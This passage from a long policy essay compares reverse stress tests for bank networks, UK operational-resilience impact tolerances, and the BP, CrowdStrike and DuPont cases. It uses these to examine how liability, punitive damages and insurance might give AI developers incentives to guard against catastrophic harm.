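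But a bank's share of *K* doesn't quite measure the harm it does to others. A bank that has neither lent to other banks nor borrowed from them cannot lose anything through the network, so the whole 10% has to come from outside. Setting *λ* to zero in the two-step formula gives it a *K* of 0.005, more than three times that of a bank in the tightly linked system. It would rank high even though its troubles would hurt no other bank.

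Battiston and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a bank's vulnerability, the loss it suffers, separately from its impact, the loss its default would cause across the network. *Systemic risk measured by systems resiliency to initial shocks* (2023) describes a test that is closer to a reverse stress test. It finds the largest shock to one bank alone that the system could withstand, and this shock is smallest for the most dangerous bank. A regulator who wanted to charge companies for the danger they pose to others should probably use a measure of this kind, and use Grigat and Caccioli's scenario to see how several shocks could combine.

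### Why a bank cannot run this test on its own

A bank knows whom it has lent to, but usually not whom those borrowers have lent to. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) shows why this matters with a made-up network of five banks. Two of them are insolvent and have identical balance sheets. The rest of the system survives if the government rescues one of them, but everyone fails if it rescues the other, solely because the two owe money to different banks. A third bank looks safe on its own books because the danger comes from its borrower's borrower.

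So a test with a system endpoint needs someone who can see the links between banks, which in practice means a public authority. Jackson and Pernoud note that the European Central Bank has data on most of its banks' largest exposures and the Bank of England has data on transactions between UK banks. Outsiders can use published totals, as Grigat and Caccioli did, but they have to guess the links.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) had much better data for *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* because they work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and could use records of actual payments between American banks. In their model, a cyberattack leaves a bank able to receive payments but unable to send any for a day, so money piles up there and other banks run short. They count a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fall far enough below their usual level.

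For the reverse stress test, they assumed that at least one of the largest banks was impaired and looked for groups of small banks that could have caused it. On 9% of days, a group of domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets was enough. Raising the limit to $50 billion increased this to 40% of days, and including small branches of foreign banks brought it to 72%. A small bank would have no reason to look for this effect on large banks in its own reverse stress test.

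Eisenbach and colleagues also used regulators' lists of large service providers' clients, which show the kind of shared dependence the FSA had hoped to find by comparing firms' tests. When they assumed that all the clients of one such provider stopped making payments at once, an average of 60% of banks, by assets, became impaired.

### Later tests and a wider endpoint

Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, used a model of the euro-area economy and about 90 of its banks to simulate many possible futures, then picked out the ones that ended in failure. In one version, failure meant that the banks' combined core capital ratio had fallen from 15.2% to 10% or less. The estimated chance of this happening within a year was 0.2%. That estimate is only as reliable as the model, but a supervisor can compare it with the cost of prevention, which was not possible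 with the rankings that the FSA accepted.

A shorter companion piece, *Enhancing financial stability*, compares three endpoints: low bank capital, an equally weighted mix of low bank capital and low lending to businesses and households, and the damage that banks do to the economy when their own troubles make them cut credit. All three led back to recessions, but of different kinds. Falling asset prices were a major threat to the banks' capital but mattered less for lending, which was more sensitive to real interest rates. Loans became scarce and expensive with the third endpoint, while with the first two, lending and interest rates fell together, partly because fewer people wanted to borrow.

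This is good evidence that the choice of endpoint matters in a realistic model as well as in a toy example. A supervisor who started only from the banks' capital would pay too little attention to some of the dangers facing their borrowers. But the equal weighting was a choice, and the model provides no way to determine how much lending is worth one point of capital.

More recently, *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) improved the search itself. The method relies on the fact that a rare disaster usually happens in something close to the most likely way. It stretches the shocks in past data to more extreme sizes while preserving which combinations are most likely, so it accounts for plausibility, which *K* leaves out. In one of the two test networks, several reinsurers share losses, and the system's loss is the amount by which each one's losses exceed its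 capital. The measure therefore starts at the point where the reinsurers become judgment-proof and somebody else presumably has to bear the rest.

Supervisors now use system-wide reverse stress tests for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* covered the UK's three clearing houses, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported that the plan included reverse stress testing under increasingly severe assumptions. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) began a test of 16 clearing houses in April 2026, with results due in early 2027. According to ESMA (2026), the reverse part makes the scenarios more severe to find the system's possible breaking points. Making existing scenarios more severe is simpler than working backward from a loss, but it may miss weaknesses to other combinations of shocks.

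ESMA is also examining, for the first time, how the clearing houses' recovery plans would affect everyone else. For instance, a clearing house can save itself by demanding more cash from its members.

### Harm that never reaches a balance sheet

Other researchers have worked on some of the technical limits of Grigat and Caccioli's model. The model is linear, so each 1% loss of a borrower's equity does the same damage to its lenders. Grigat and Caccioli say this tends to overstate losses, which makes their shocks a lower limit on what a real crisis would need. Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2016), in *Distress Propagation in Complex Networks*, had already developed a non-linear version of DebtRank. Banks in the 2017 model also don't respond to their losses. Baes and Schaanning (2023), in *Reverse stress testing: Scenario design for macroprudential stress tests*, let each bank respond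 as well as it can, then look for the shocks that still cause the most contagion through forced sales.

A more basic limit is that the model measures harm only in bank equity. With the endpoint moved from one bank to all of them, the model counts all the damage banks do to each other, but this adds only the losses of other banks' shareholders. It still leaves out people such as a builder who loses her job when the banks stop lending.

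An AI regulator who wanted a similar test would need a substitute for the matrix of leverages. Loan contracts record each link between banks in euros. Nobody keeps a similar record of how much harm would follow if a hospital's AI system gave bad advice for a week, or if someone used a model to help make a weapon. Many of the weapon's victims would have no link to the developer before they were hurt.

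A map of shared dependence looks like the easiest part to build. If thousands of companies run on the same model, a fault in it could hit them at once, much like the failure of the banks' service provider. A regulator could start by asking developers for their client lists, though this would cover accidents among customers much better than deliberate misuse against people who aren't customers.

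## UK rules on service disruption: failure as intolerable harm to customers

A bank's customers can suffer without the bank losing much. If its payment system fails on a Friday afternoon, a customer may miss the payment on a house while the bank's capital barely changes. Since March 2022, UK rules have required banks, insurers, payment companies and some other financial firms to work out how long a service could be down before customers suffered harm that would be hard to undo.

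Two regulators wrote the rules: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Their joint paper, *Operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2021), says that firms should consider how disruption can have "impacts beyond their own commercial interests". Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within the limits they had set for themselves.

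### From a service to a time limit

Under the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021), a firm first identifies its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to at least one client, or put the financial system or the orderly running of markets at risk. Each service has to be specific. "Providing mortgages" is too broad, but giving customers online access to their mortgage accounts would qualify. Payroll doesn't count because its users are inside the firm.

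Next, for each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time, though firms can add other measures, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. The PRA suggests finding it by assuming the service is down for a certain period, judging the effect, and trying longer periods until the effect becomes serious.

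The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information the service depends on, including those of its suppliers. Finally, it tests whether it could restore the service in time after a severe but plausible disruption, such as corrupted data or the loss of a supplier. If it couldn't, it has to fix the weakness. The board must approve the written record of this work.

The FCA illustrates the steps with an invented payments company, Firm A. About a million people use its e-wallet each day, only through a phone app. Many may rely on it for all their bills, and some have no card, so they cannot get their money if the app goes down. Firm A sets its tolerance at two hours. Its UK customers make about 750,000 transactions a day, so a two-hour outage would block about 62,500 of them if they were spread evenly.

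When Firm A tests itself against the loss of outside suppliers, it finds weaknesses in its reliance on the app and on its cloud providers. It adds a website as a backup and looks for alternative providers with data centres in more places.

The example explains how Firm A uses its two-hour limit much more clearly than how it chose that limit. The same facts could support one hour or four. Firm B, which handles insurance claims, allows itself two days because drivers will want a courtesy car soon after an accident, but that reason could equally justify one day.

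Even in the regulator's own example, a firm that is supposed to start from harm to others ends up using a limit on its own costs. Firm C, an asset manager, cannot settle on an overall tolerance for its system for placing trades, so it falls back on its existing £30 million limit on what it will pay out for trading errors. That limit reflects clients' losses only to the extent that the firm compensates them.

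### What counts as intolerable

The FCA advised firms that intolerable harm is harm from which consumers "cannot easily recover", though it did not set a fixed definition. For example, a firm might be unable to put a client back in the correct financial position or to remedy serious non-financial effects. With ordinary harm or inconvenience, the firm can put things right so that clients feel no ill effects in the medium or long term.

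If a failed payment leaves a customer with a £40 late fee, the bank can refund the fee. If the payment was for a house and the seller has since sold to someone else, the bank can compensate the customer but can't get them the house.

Firms must also consider how many customers a disruption would affect, how vulnerable they are, how much money they might lose, and whether they would lose access to a service or control of their data. Other factors include damage to confidence and whether problems could spread to other firms. The firm's own financial loss and damaged reputation count only where they could harm its clients, the financial system or markets. In the bank tests, by contrast, harm to customers counted only if it caused the bank a loss.

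The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers, turned this into a one-page scale running from inconvenience to intolerable harm. The top level of its *Indicators of Harm and Intolerable Harm* (2025) includes risk to life and irreversible loss, but also growing media attention and customer complaints. Many complaints are about problems a firm can fix in an afternoon. Asking whether customers can recover separates serious cases from minor ones better than this list does.

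Recoverability alone doesn't determine how serious a harm is, though. If a customer permanently loses £5 and a business loses £5 million but gets it back a year later, the business has probably suffered the greater harm.

### How close this comes to a reverse stress test

The PRA tells firms to set their tolerances on the assumption that a disruption will occur, without considering its cause or probability. The firm therefore decides what would be intolerable before considering how likely it is, much as a reverse stress test fixes the endpoint first. Neither regulator calls this exercise a reverse stress test, however, and the PRA reserves that name for its separate rule on the failure of a firm's business plan.

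The PRA also expects firms to test some scenarios in which they think they will exceed their tolerance, because managers and supervisors can learn from them. The Investment Association (2021), which represents asset managers, advised its members that it is just as important to understand the scenarios a firm cannot handle as those it can.

The search is where the exercises differ. Let *T*(*s*) be how long scenario *s* keeps a service down, and let *τ* be the tolerance. A firm following the UK rules chooses some severe scenarios and checks whether *T*(*s*) ≤ *τ* in each. A reverse stress test with the same endpoint would be:

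> find the *s* that makes *f*(*s*) as large as possible, among all scenarios with *T*(*s*) > *τ*.

A firm that chooses its own scenarios can miss the most likely way of exceeding its tolerance. Firm A might prepare for the loss of a data centre and never consider that a routine software update could lock everyone out. Running the full search would not take much more work, because the firm already has an endpoint and a map of what the service depends on. But the firm would need to do some ranking by plausibility, and the PRA doesn't want firms to spend too much time on the relative probability of incidents.

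The time limit is an intermediate endpoint because it measures the length of an outage rather than the harm to customers. It is a fairly good one because outages are easy to measure and the harm tends to grow the longer they last. But both regulators have firms set the tolerance for a single disruption. If Firm A's app failed for an hour and fifty minutes every day for a month, the firm would never exceed its two-hour tolerance, even though the repeated outages would have badly affected many of its customers.

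### Six hours for the customers, eight for the firm

Banks and insurers answer to both the FCA and the PRA, so they may need two tolerances for the same service. They set the FCA tolerance by considering harm to clients and risk to markets, so it is a public-harm endpoint. The PRA tolerance is partly a company endpoint, because firms consider their own soundness, and partly a public one, because insurers also consider the protection of policyholders and large enough firms consider UK financial stability.

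The PRA gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers have trouble settling their trades and may suffer harm. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation threatens the firm itself. If the firm planned only for its own survival, it would aim to recover within eight hours and might consider a seven-hour outage a success. Because it also has to consider harm to its customers, it invests in recovering within six.

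Some firms objected that separate tolerances would be impractical and burdensome. The regulators replied that each regulator had to pursue the objectives Parliament had given it, but they conceded that a firm can set both tolerances at the same point if appropriate, or concentrate on the stricter one. A firm that concentrates on the stricter one must show that it has considered both regulators' objectives, that its recovery plans would also work over the longer period, and that it has run its tests with the longer tolerance in mind.

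The regulators wanted the firm to test for eight hours, even though it intends to recover in six, because a short tolerance might narrow the range of scenarios it considers. For instance, if a fire destroyed the firm's main data centre, recovery within six hours might be impossible, but taking seven hours rather than nine could still decide whether the firm survived.

This is a useful precedent for an AI developer that wants to use company and public-harm endpoints side by side, but the developer probably couldn't concentrate on the stricter one. The securities firm can because both its limits measure how long a service is disrupted, so a service restored within six hours also meets the eight-hour limit. If preparing for one failure does little about the other, as with the slump and the malfunction in the earlier toy example, an AI developer would have to run both tests in full. The PRA recognises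 a version of this problem and expects firms to understand whether different scenarios would breach the two tolerances, even when both are set at the same number of hours.

### Objections and results

Most of the 73 responses to the FCA's proposals were supportive. Some respondents wanted the FCA to clarify what "intolerable harm" meant. The FCA answered with its list of factors and its test of recoverability, but said that the details would vary between firms and sectors and that firms were best placed to set their own tolerances.

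That is reasonable for rules that cover both stock exchanges and payment apps. But a longer tolerance is cheaper to meet, so firms have a reason to set one. According to FIN's *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024), the FCA found that firms had set a wide range of tolerances and had not always justified them well. Some had also left services off their lists because competitors could provide them if necessary.

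The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the whole financial system, itself sets a tolerance for how quickly critical payments should resume after an incident. As of March 2024, it had set a tolerance only for payments, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. The committee also built this tolerance into a cyber stress test planned for 2022. FStech's *UK banks to face tougher BoE ‘cyber stress test’* reported that participants would have to document how they would meet the tolerance, or what the impact might be if they couldn't.

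Another respondent argued that a limit set at the point of intolerable harm comes too late, and that an earlier one would leave time for prevention. The FCA replied that firms can act sooner, that other rules deal with prevention, and that firms have to build resilience before they reach the limit. This reply is convincing for an outage, because the firm can track how much time it has left. An hour after its app fails, Firm A knows it has another hour before the limit. The objection is much stronger when the harm happens all at once.

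The FCA reviewed firms' self-assessments and published its observations on 27 March 2026. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress but recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack or a major failure at a supplier. These were realistic possibilities, since Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare had all had outages in 2025.

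The law firm HFW summarised the FCA's detailed findings in *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*. The FCA praised firms that combined time limits with other measures of harm. It also praised those that tested scenarios they couldn't handle and then documented plans to fix the weaknesses. Other firms had mapped their technology but neglected their staff, buildings and suppliers.

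Some firms stated that they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested severe enough ones. According to the law firm Covington, the FCA questioned whether boards had the assurance they needed to approve such a statement. The European Central Bank had a similar concern about banks that reached its target loss only in outlandish scenarios.

The FCA also found that some firms did not separate harm to consumers from harm to markets. The law firms describe the remedy slightly differently. HFW reported that firms should set a separate tolerance for each, while A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026) said the FCA wants firms to identify when each kind of harm would occur. The 2021 policy had asked for one FCA tolerance per service, set at whichever harm would come first, so firms with a single tolerance had some excuse.

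The distinction still matters because the two kinds of harm call for different responses, and a single number doesn't show which one the firm had in mind. Prices may become unreliable within minutes of a stock exchange failing, long before any saver loses money. If a small bank's app fails, a customer may be unable to buy food while markets carry on as normal.

It is harder to tell whether the rules have made customers safer. In 2021, the FCA said it expected the number or type of incidents to improve over the longer term. According to the FCA's *Minimising the impact of operational disruptions*, incidents at consumer firms rose from 644 in 2021 to 749 in 2024, and those at wholesale firms rose from 204 to 319. Those figures stop before the 2025 deadline, and the rise may reflect better reporting. They also don't show how long each incident lasted, which is what the rules try to limit. New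 reporting requirements from March 2027 should help the FCA understand the impact of incidents as well as their number.

### Harm without an outage

Part of this approach would suit an AI developer well. If hospitals and banks depend on its model, the developer could set a time limit for restoring each service and test whether it could meet that limit. UK regulators have already begun to oversee outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Such rules would help the people who suffer when a model stops working.

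But many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI would come from a model that is working. If someone uses a model to help make a weapon, there is no outage, and no one should want the service restored quickly. Under an exception in the UK rules, a firm should generally not restore a service within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm, for example by spreading a computer virus. An AI developer would need to make this exception its main rule and set a limit on how long a dangerous model could stay available.

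A time limit of either kind works only if the harm builds up gradually and stops when the firm acts. Let *H*(*t*) be the harm after *t* hours. If it rises by 5 units an hour and 10 units would be intolerable, the limit is two hours. But if a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers that allow it to run, and used them months later to help with an attack, *H*(*t*) would stay at zero for months and then jump far past 10. Switching off the developer's own service in the meantime would not prevent this. The developer would have to put its endpoint at the theft, before anyone is hurt.

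If the first use of the model could do irreversible damage, the tolerance would be zero. That might be the right standard, but it doesn't help in planning a recovery, which is what the UK rules are mostly about. The PRA tells firms that these tests should not focus on preventing incidents, but when a disaster would be irreversible, the developer can work on little other than prevention.

Another problem is that the FCA's definition covers a firm's own clients, and other people only through risks to the financial system and markets. Someone poisoned with a weapon that a model helped to design may be neither a client of the developer nor part of any financial disruption. A regulator could rewrite the definition to include everyone, but the exercise would become much harder. Firm A can set a tolerance because it knows who uses its app, how often they pay and whether they have a card, while an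 AI developer has no such information about the strangers its model might harm.

The recoverability test is easier to transfer, because it applies to anyone and doesn't depend on a particular kind of accident. Its threshold is also low, since intolerable harm to one client is enough under the FCA's definition, whereas legal definitions of AI catastrophe generally require much larger-scale harm. But death is irrecoverable, so the test would put one death and a million deaths in the same category. A developer deciding which scenarios to work on first would also need to count the victims.

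The rules also depend on a regulator that can enforce them. The FCA expects firms to report any failure to meet a tolerance. It can demand to see their self-assessments, and it can use its legal powers to require specific steps if a firm disputes its guidance. Even so, some firms told the regulator that they could recover from anything. An AI developer that adopted tolerances voluntarily could make the same claim, and nobody would have the authority to reject it.

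The UK authorities have begun to address advanced AI, but mainly as a danger financial firms should prepare for. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a statement setting out what they expected of firms on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. A bank whose systems fail after an AI-assisted attack still has to restore them within its tolerance, whoever built the model.

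## Companies that survived or profited from the harm they caused

A test that starts from a company's own losses finds public disasters only to the extent that the company pays for them, and the share companies pay varies widely. BP paid heavily for an oil spill and survived. The security company CrowdStrike paid little for a software fault that cost its customers billions. DuPont polluted drinking water for decades and probably made money by not preventing it.

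### BP paid for much of the damage

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the BP well beneath it leaked 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. By January 2018 the spill had cost BP about $65 billion, Bousso reported in *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*. A court-supervised settlement program had received nearly 400,000 claims. Those resolved in the previous few months had cost about seven times what BP expected, so the company still couldn't estimate its loss very well almost eight years after the spill.

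Everyone else's losses are harder to estimate. After six years of work, scientists put the damage to the Gulf's natural resources at $17.2 billion, according to Virginia Tech's *BP oil spill did $17.2 billion in damage to natural resources* (2017). That figure leaves out the deaths and the income that fishermen and hotel owners lost, whereas BP's $65 billion includes compensation for some of that income, along with fines and the cleanup. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that BP paid for a large share of the harm. It could hardly have avoided paying, because television stations showed the oil for months, everyone knew whose well it was, and BP had the money.

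BP still survived. Its shares had lost about a third of their value by July 2015, when it agreed to settle the federal and state claims, but they rose nearly 5% on the news (Smith, 2015, *BP to pay $18 billion to settle all federal, state claims*). Paying in instalments has also made the settlement easier to afford. BP is paying $8.8 billion for restoring natural resources in yearly instalments over 15 years, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council's *Annual Financial Summary Report*. In 2025 it paid $1.2 billion towards the spill settlement and still reduced its debt, according to its finance chief in MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

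A reverse stress test that started from BP's insolvency would have left out the largest oil spill in American history, because BP survived it. Starting from a loss of $50 billion would have included the spill. For a rich company that pays for most of the harm it does, a test that starts from the company's own losses might only need a lower threshold.

### CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the loss

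On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed. In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Airlines had the highest average loss, at $143 million each. Parametrix expected that the companies' own cyber insurance would probably cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. The estimate excludes losses to smaller companies, foreign companies, and stranded passengers.

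CrowdStrike's own direct costs over the following six months were in the tens of millions of dollars, and it also gave customers free products to keep them. Its revenue still grew 29%, to about $3.95 billion, in the fiscal year ending in January 2025.

Contracts explain some of the gap. Delta's chief executive said the CrowdStrike outage had cost his airline $500 million, Fortune reported. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the company's contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of that loss.

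CrowdStrike's shares, however, fell by about a third within a few weeks, which cut its market value by well over $20 billion. They were above their old price by early 2025, but for a while shareholders had lost far more on paper than Parametrix estimated customers had. A bank-style test that started from a loss of market confidence might well have found the faulty update, and the company had a strong reason to prevent another one.

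That reason existed because CrowdStrike had harmed its own customers, who could leave. People who live near a factory usually have no business to take elsewhere. Shapira and Zingales (2026) report in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that, in studies of corporate misconduct, companies' reputations suffer much less when they harm outsiders than when they harm the people they deal with. Their own paper examines a company that harmed its neighbours.

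### DuPont and the price of an incinerator

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the nonstick coating. Its West Virginia plant released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct a decision DuPont's executives made in May 1984.

People at DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic, didn't break down and built up in human blood. The company had monitored seven babies whose mothers worked with it, and two had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. Employees then quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it. The executives could stop using the chemical, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or do nothing. They chose to do nothing, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

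The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimated the harm to the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts, counting only the extra cases of six diseases that an independent science panel had linked to PFOA. For kidney cancer, this meant 21 additional cases for each year of exposure. They valued each lost life at $3.6 million and calculated a health cost of $369 million. This estimate is low because it excludes environmental damage, patients' reduced quality of life, and everyone who lived further away. Even by this estimate, if the incinerator had stopped nearly all the pollution, each dollar spent on it would have prevented about $20 of harm.

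Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont paid or committed a little over $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical monitoring. These penalties were a much weaker reason to build an incinerator in 1984 than the total suggests, because most of the money was due decades later. Safe government debt paid 9.8% in 1984, and at that rate a dollar grows to about $22 in 33 years. The largest payment, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was therefore worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together were worth about $100 million.

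They were also uncertain. If *p* is the chance that DuPont would be caught, the incinerator paid for itself only if

> *p* × $100 million > $18.8 million,

or if *p* was above roughly 19%. An executive who put the chance at 10% would have expected the pollution to cost the company $10 million, less than 3% of the harm.

Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's executives would have put the chance of being caught below 19%, because the company was caught only through several unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case. Candid emails survived. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be 6.25%.

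This argument probably understates the chance of catching DuPont, because the 6.25% covers only one way of doing so and there were presumably others. It also seems to slightly overstate the cost of the incinerator, because $18.8 million is about what it would cost to run one forever. Running it until 2013 would have cost about $15 million, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties for admitting to risks they hadn't reported. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Keeping quiet about risks had evidently been normal and fairly safe, and polluting was probably the profitable choice.

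The decision was even safer for the people who made it. By 2003, when the press began to cover the pollution seriously, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. News coverage did not connect the other ten with the pollution.

Counting later settlements would change little. In August 2026 a judge approved New Jersey's settlements with 3M and with DuPont and its affiliates, worth up to $2.5 billion, according to *Federal Judge Approves $2.5B in New Jersey PFAS Settlements* (2026) by Taft, a law firm that helped to represent the state. The DuPont group's part includes $875 million over 25 years (DuPont, 2025). That money is for other sites, but even if all $875 million had been for the 1984 decision, and the companies paid it in equal instalments, it would have been worth only about $6 million in 1984.

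A reverse stress test that started from DuPont's own ruin would probably not have helped, because hiding the harm would have counted as a way to prevent that ruin. DuPont's staff already knew that PFOA could badly hurt the company, and called it the "number one legal issue". Working backward from a ruinous lawsuit, they would have found that the company had to pollute and outsiders had to find out. DuPont worked to prevent the second, and a company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down about PFOA. When scientists asked for money to study its effects in 1991, executives eventually refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued".

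### When the harm is bigger than the company

BP, CrowdStrike and DuPont could all have paid more than they did, but a company that causes a large enough disaster can't pay for all the damage, however good the courts are. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell's larger example was an electric company with $100 million building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

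Let *x* be what a company spends on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *H* the harm, and *A* the company's assets. Society is best off if the company picks the *x* that minimizes

> *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

But a company that only wants to minimize its own costs replaces *H* with the smaller of *H* and *A*. When the harm exceeds its assets, it minimizes

> *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

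Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and there is a 1% chance that its model causes $1,000 billion of harm. Spending $2 billion on safety would halve that chance to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by 0.5% of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion, so the work is well worth doing. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.25 billion, and it keeps the $2 billion instead. The company would need at least $400 billion to lose for the work to pay for itself.

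In this example, nobody hides anything, courts always find the culprit, and the culprit pays at once. These courts are far more effective than the ones DuPont faced.

The next table shows what happens if the harm is larger or smaller while the chances stay the same.

| Harm if the accident happens | Company's loss | Value to society of halving the risk | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
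| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |

The last column stops rising at $50 billion. Human extinction would be another row with $50 billion in that column, so a test that starts from bankruptcy doesn't separate accidents that only bankrupt the company from those that cause extinction. The most plausible failure is usually one that only just bankrupts the company, so the company will prepare for an accident of that size.

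The ceiling also matters during a disaster. Once the harm has passed $50 billion, the company has no financial reason to stop it from reaching $500 billion. If containing it would cost money, the owners might do better to spend that money trying to save the business, even if the attempt is unlikely to work.

A company's directors would die in a human extinction, and most presumably want to avoid that. This motive may do more good than any of these incentives, but it doesn't come from the company's accounts, and directors who rely on it are no longer using a company endpoint.

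### Making the harm come back

The law determines how much of the harm it causes a company has to pay for, and legislators could make companies pay for more. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has developed this idea furthest for AI. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the parts of his plan: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

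Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The usual alternative is negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. If a pet tiger injures someone, its owner has to pay, however good the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for applying strict liability to the development of frontier AI.

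Strict liability spares victims from having to prove carelessness, but the company's assets still limit what it can pay. Shavell found that negligence can work better when a company can't pay in full, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example above, a careful company would avoid an expected loss of 1% of its assets instead of reducing that loss to 0.5%. The safety work would then be worth its cost to any company with more than $200 billion in assets, instead of $400 billion. The developer with $50 billion would still decline to do it, and a court would have to know what proper care was, which is far from settled for AI.

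### Punishing the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for the risk of such a catastrophe earlier, when a similar but smaller accident happens and the company can still pay.

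Suppose the developer's carelessness also creates a 50% chance of a small accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion (1% of $1,000 billion), and the company would bear only $0.5 billion of that. To make it bear the other $9.5 billion, a court would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, because that accident has only a 50% chance of happening. If the $2 billion of safety work halves both risks, it would then cut the company's expected losses by about $5 billion, the same as society's.

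The award is 190 times the damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. Shapira and Zingales also point out that judges and juries tend to look at how rich the defendant is, when the theory requires them to consider other things. Here they would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the estimates from experts on each side might differ a thousandfold.

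A company could also prevent the small accidents and ignore the large one. For example, a filter that costs $0.5 billion might cut the chance of the small accident from 50% to 5% but do nothing about the catastrophe. The company would buy it because it saves $8.6 billion in expected damages. After that, the $2 billion of safety work would save only about $0.7 billion more, so the company would decline it again. The public would still face a 1% chance of catastrophe, and most of the small accidents that might have warned it would no longer happen.

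Weil conceded this problem in the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would tie punitive damages closely to how much a company's efforts to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. A company would then pay little extra for a failure that a filter could have fixed, and much more for one with the same causes as a catastrophe. This is the right correction, but a court would need to know how AI catastrophes happen to apply it, and researchers still disagree about that.

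### Who would insure it?

An insurer can pay for harm that exceeds the developer's assets. If the developer had to buy full cover, a fair premium would be $10 billion at a 1% risk and $5 billion at 0.5%. The safety work would cut the premium by $5 billion, so the developer would do it.

The government would have to make insurance compulsory, because a company that can't pay for the whole loss has little reason to buy full cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would not have had to pay. Large companies may not insure much either. BP said in its 2017 annual report that it generally buys insurance only where laws or contracts require it.

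Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance improves safety if the insurer can see how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly, but weakens the company's incentive to take care if the insurer can't. Checking whether a model will behave well in situations its developer never tested is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers, so an insured developer that no longer fears for its own assets might take less care.

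The size of the largest losses is a harder problem for insurance. A loss of $1,000 billion would exceed the total capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), which was somewhat over $700 billion in 2025. Insurers would also be judgment-proof, because once a disaster was large enough to ruin them, they would have no financial reason to care how much larger it got. They would also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

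Insurers have become warier of even ordinary AI risks. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Specialist firms have begun to sell cover for specific failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information. This cover is useful to businesses that run chatbots, but it is much narrower than what Weil proposes.

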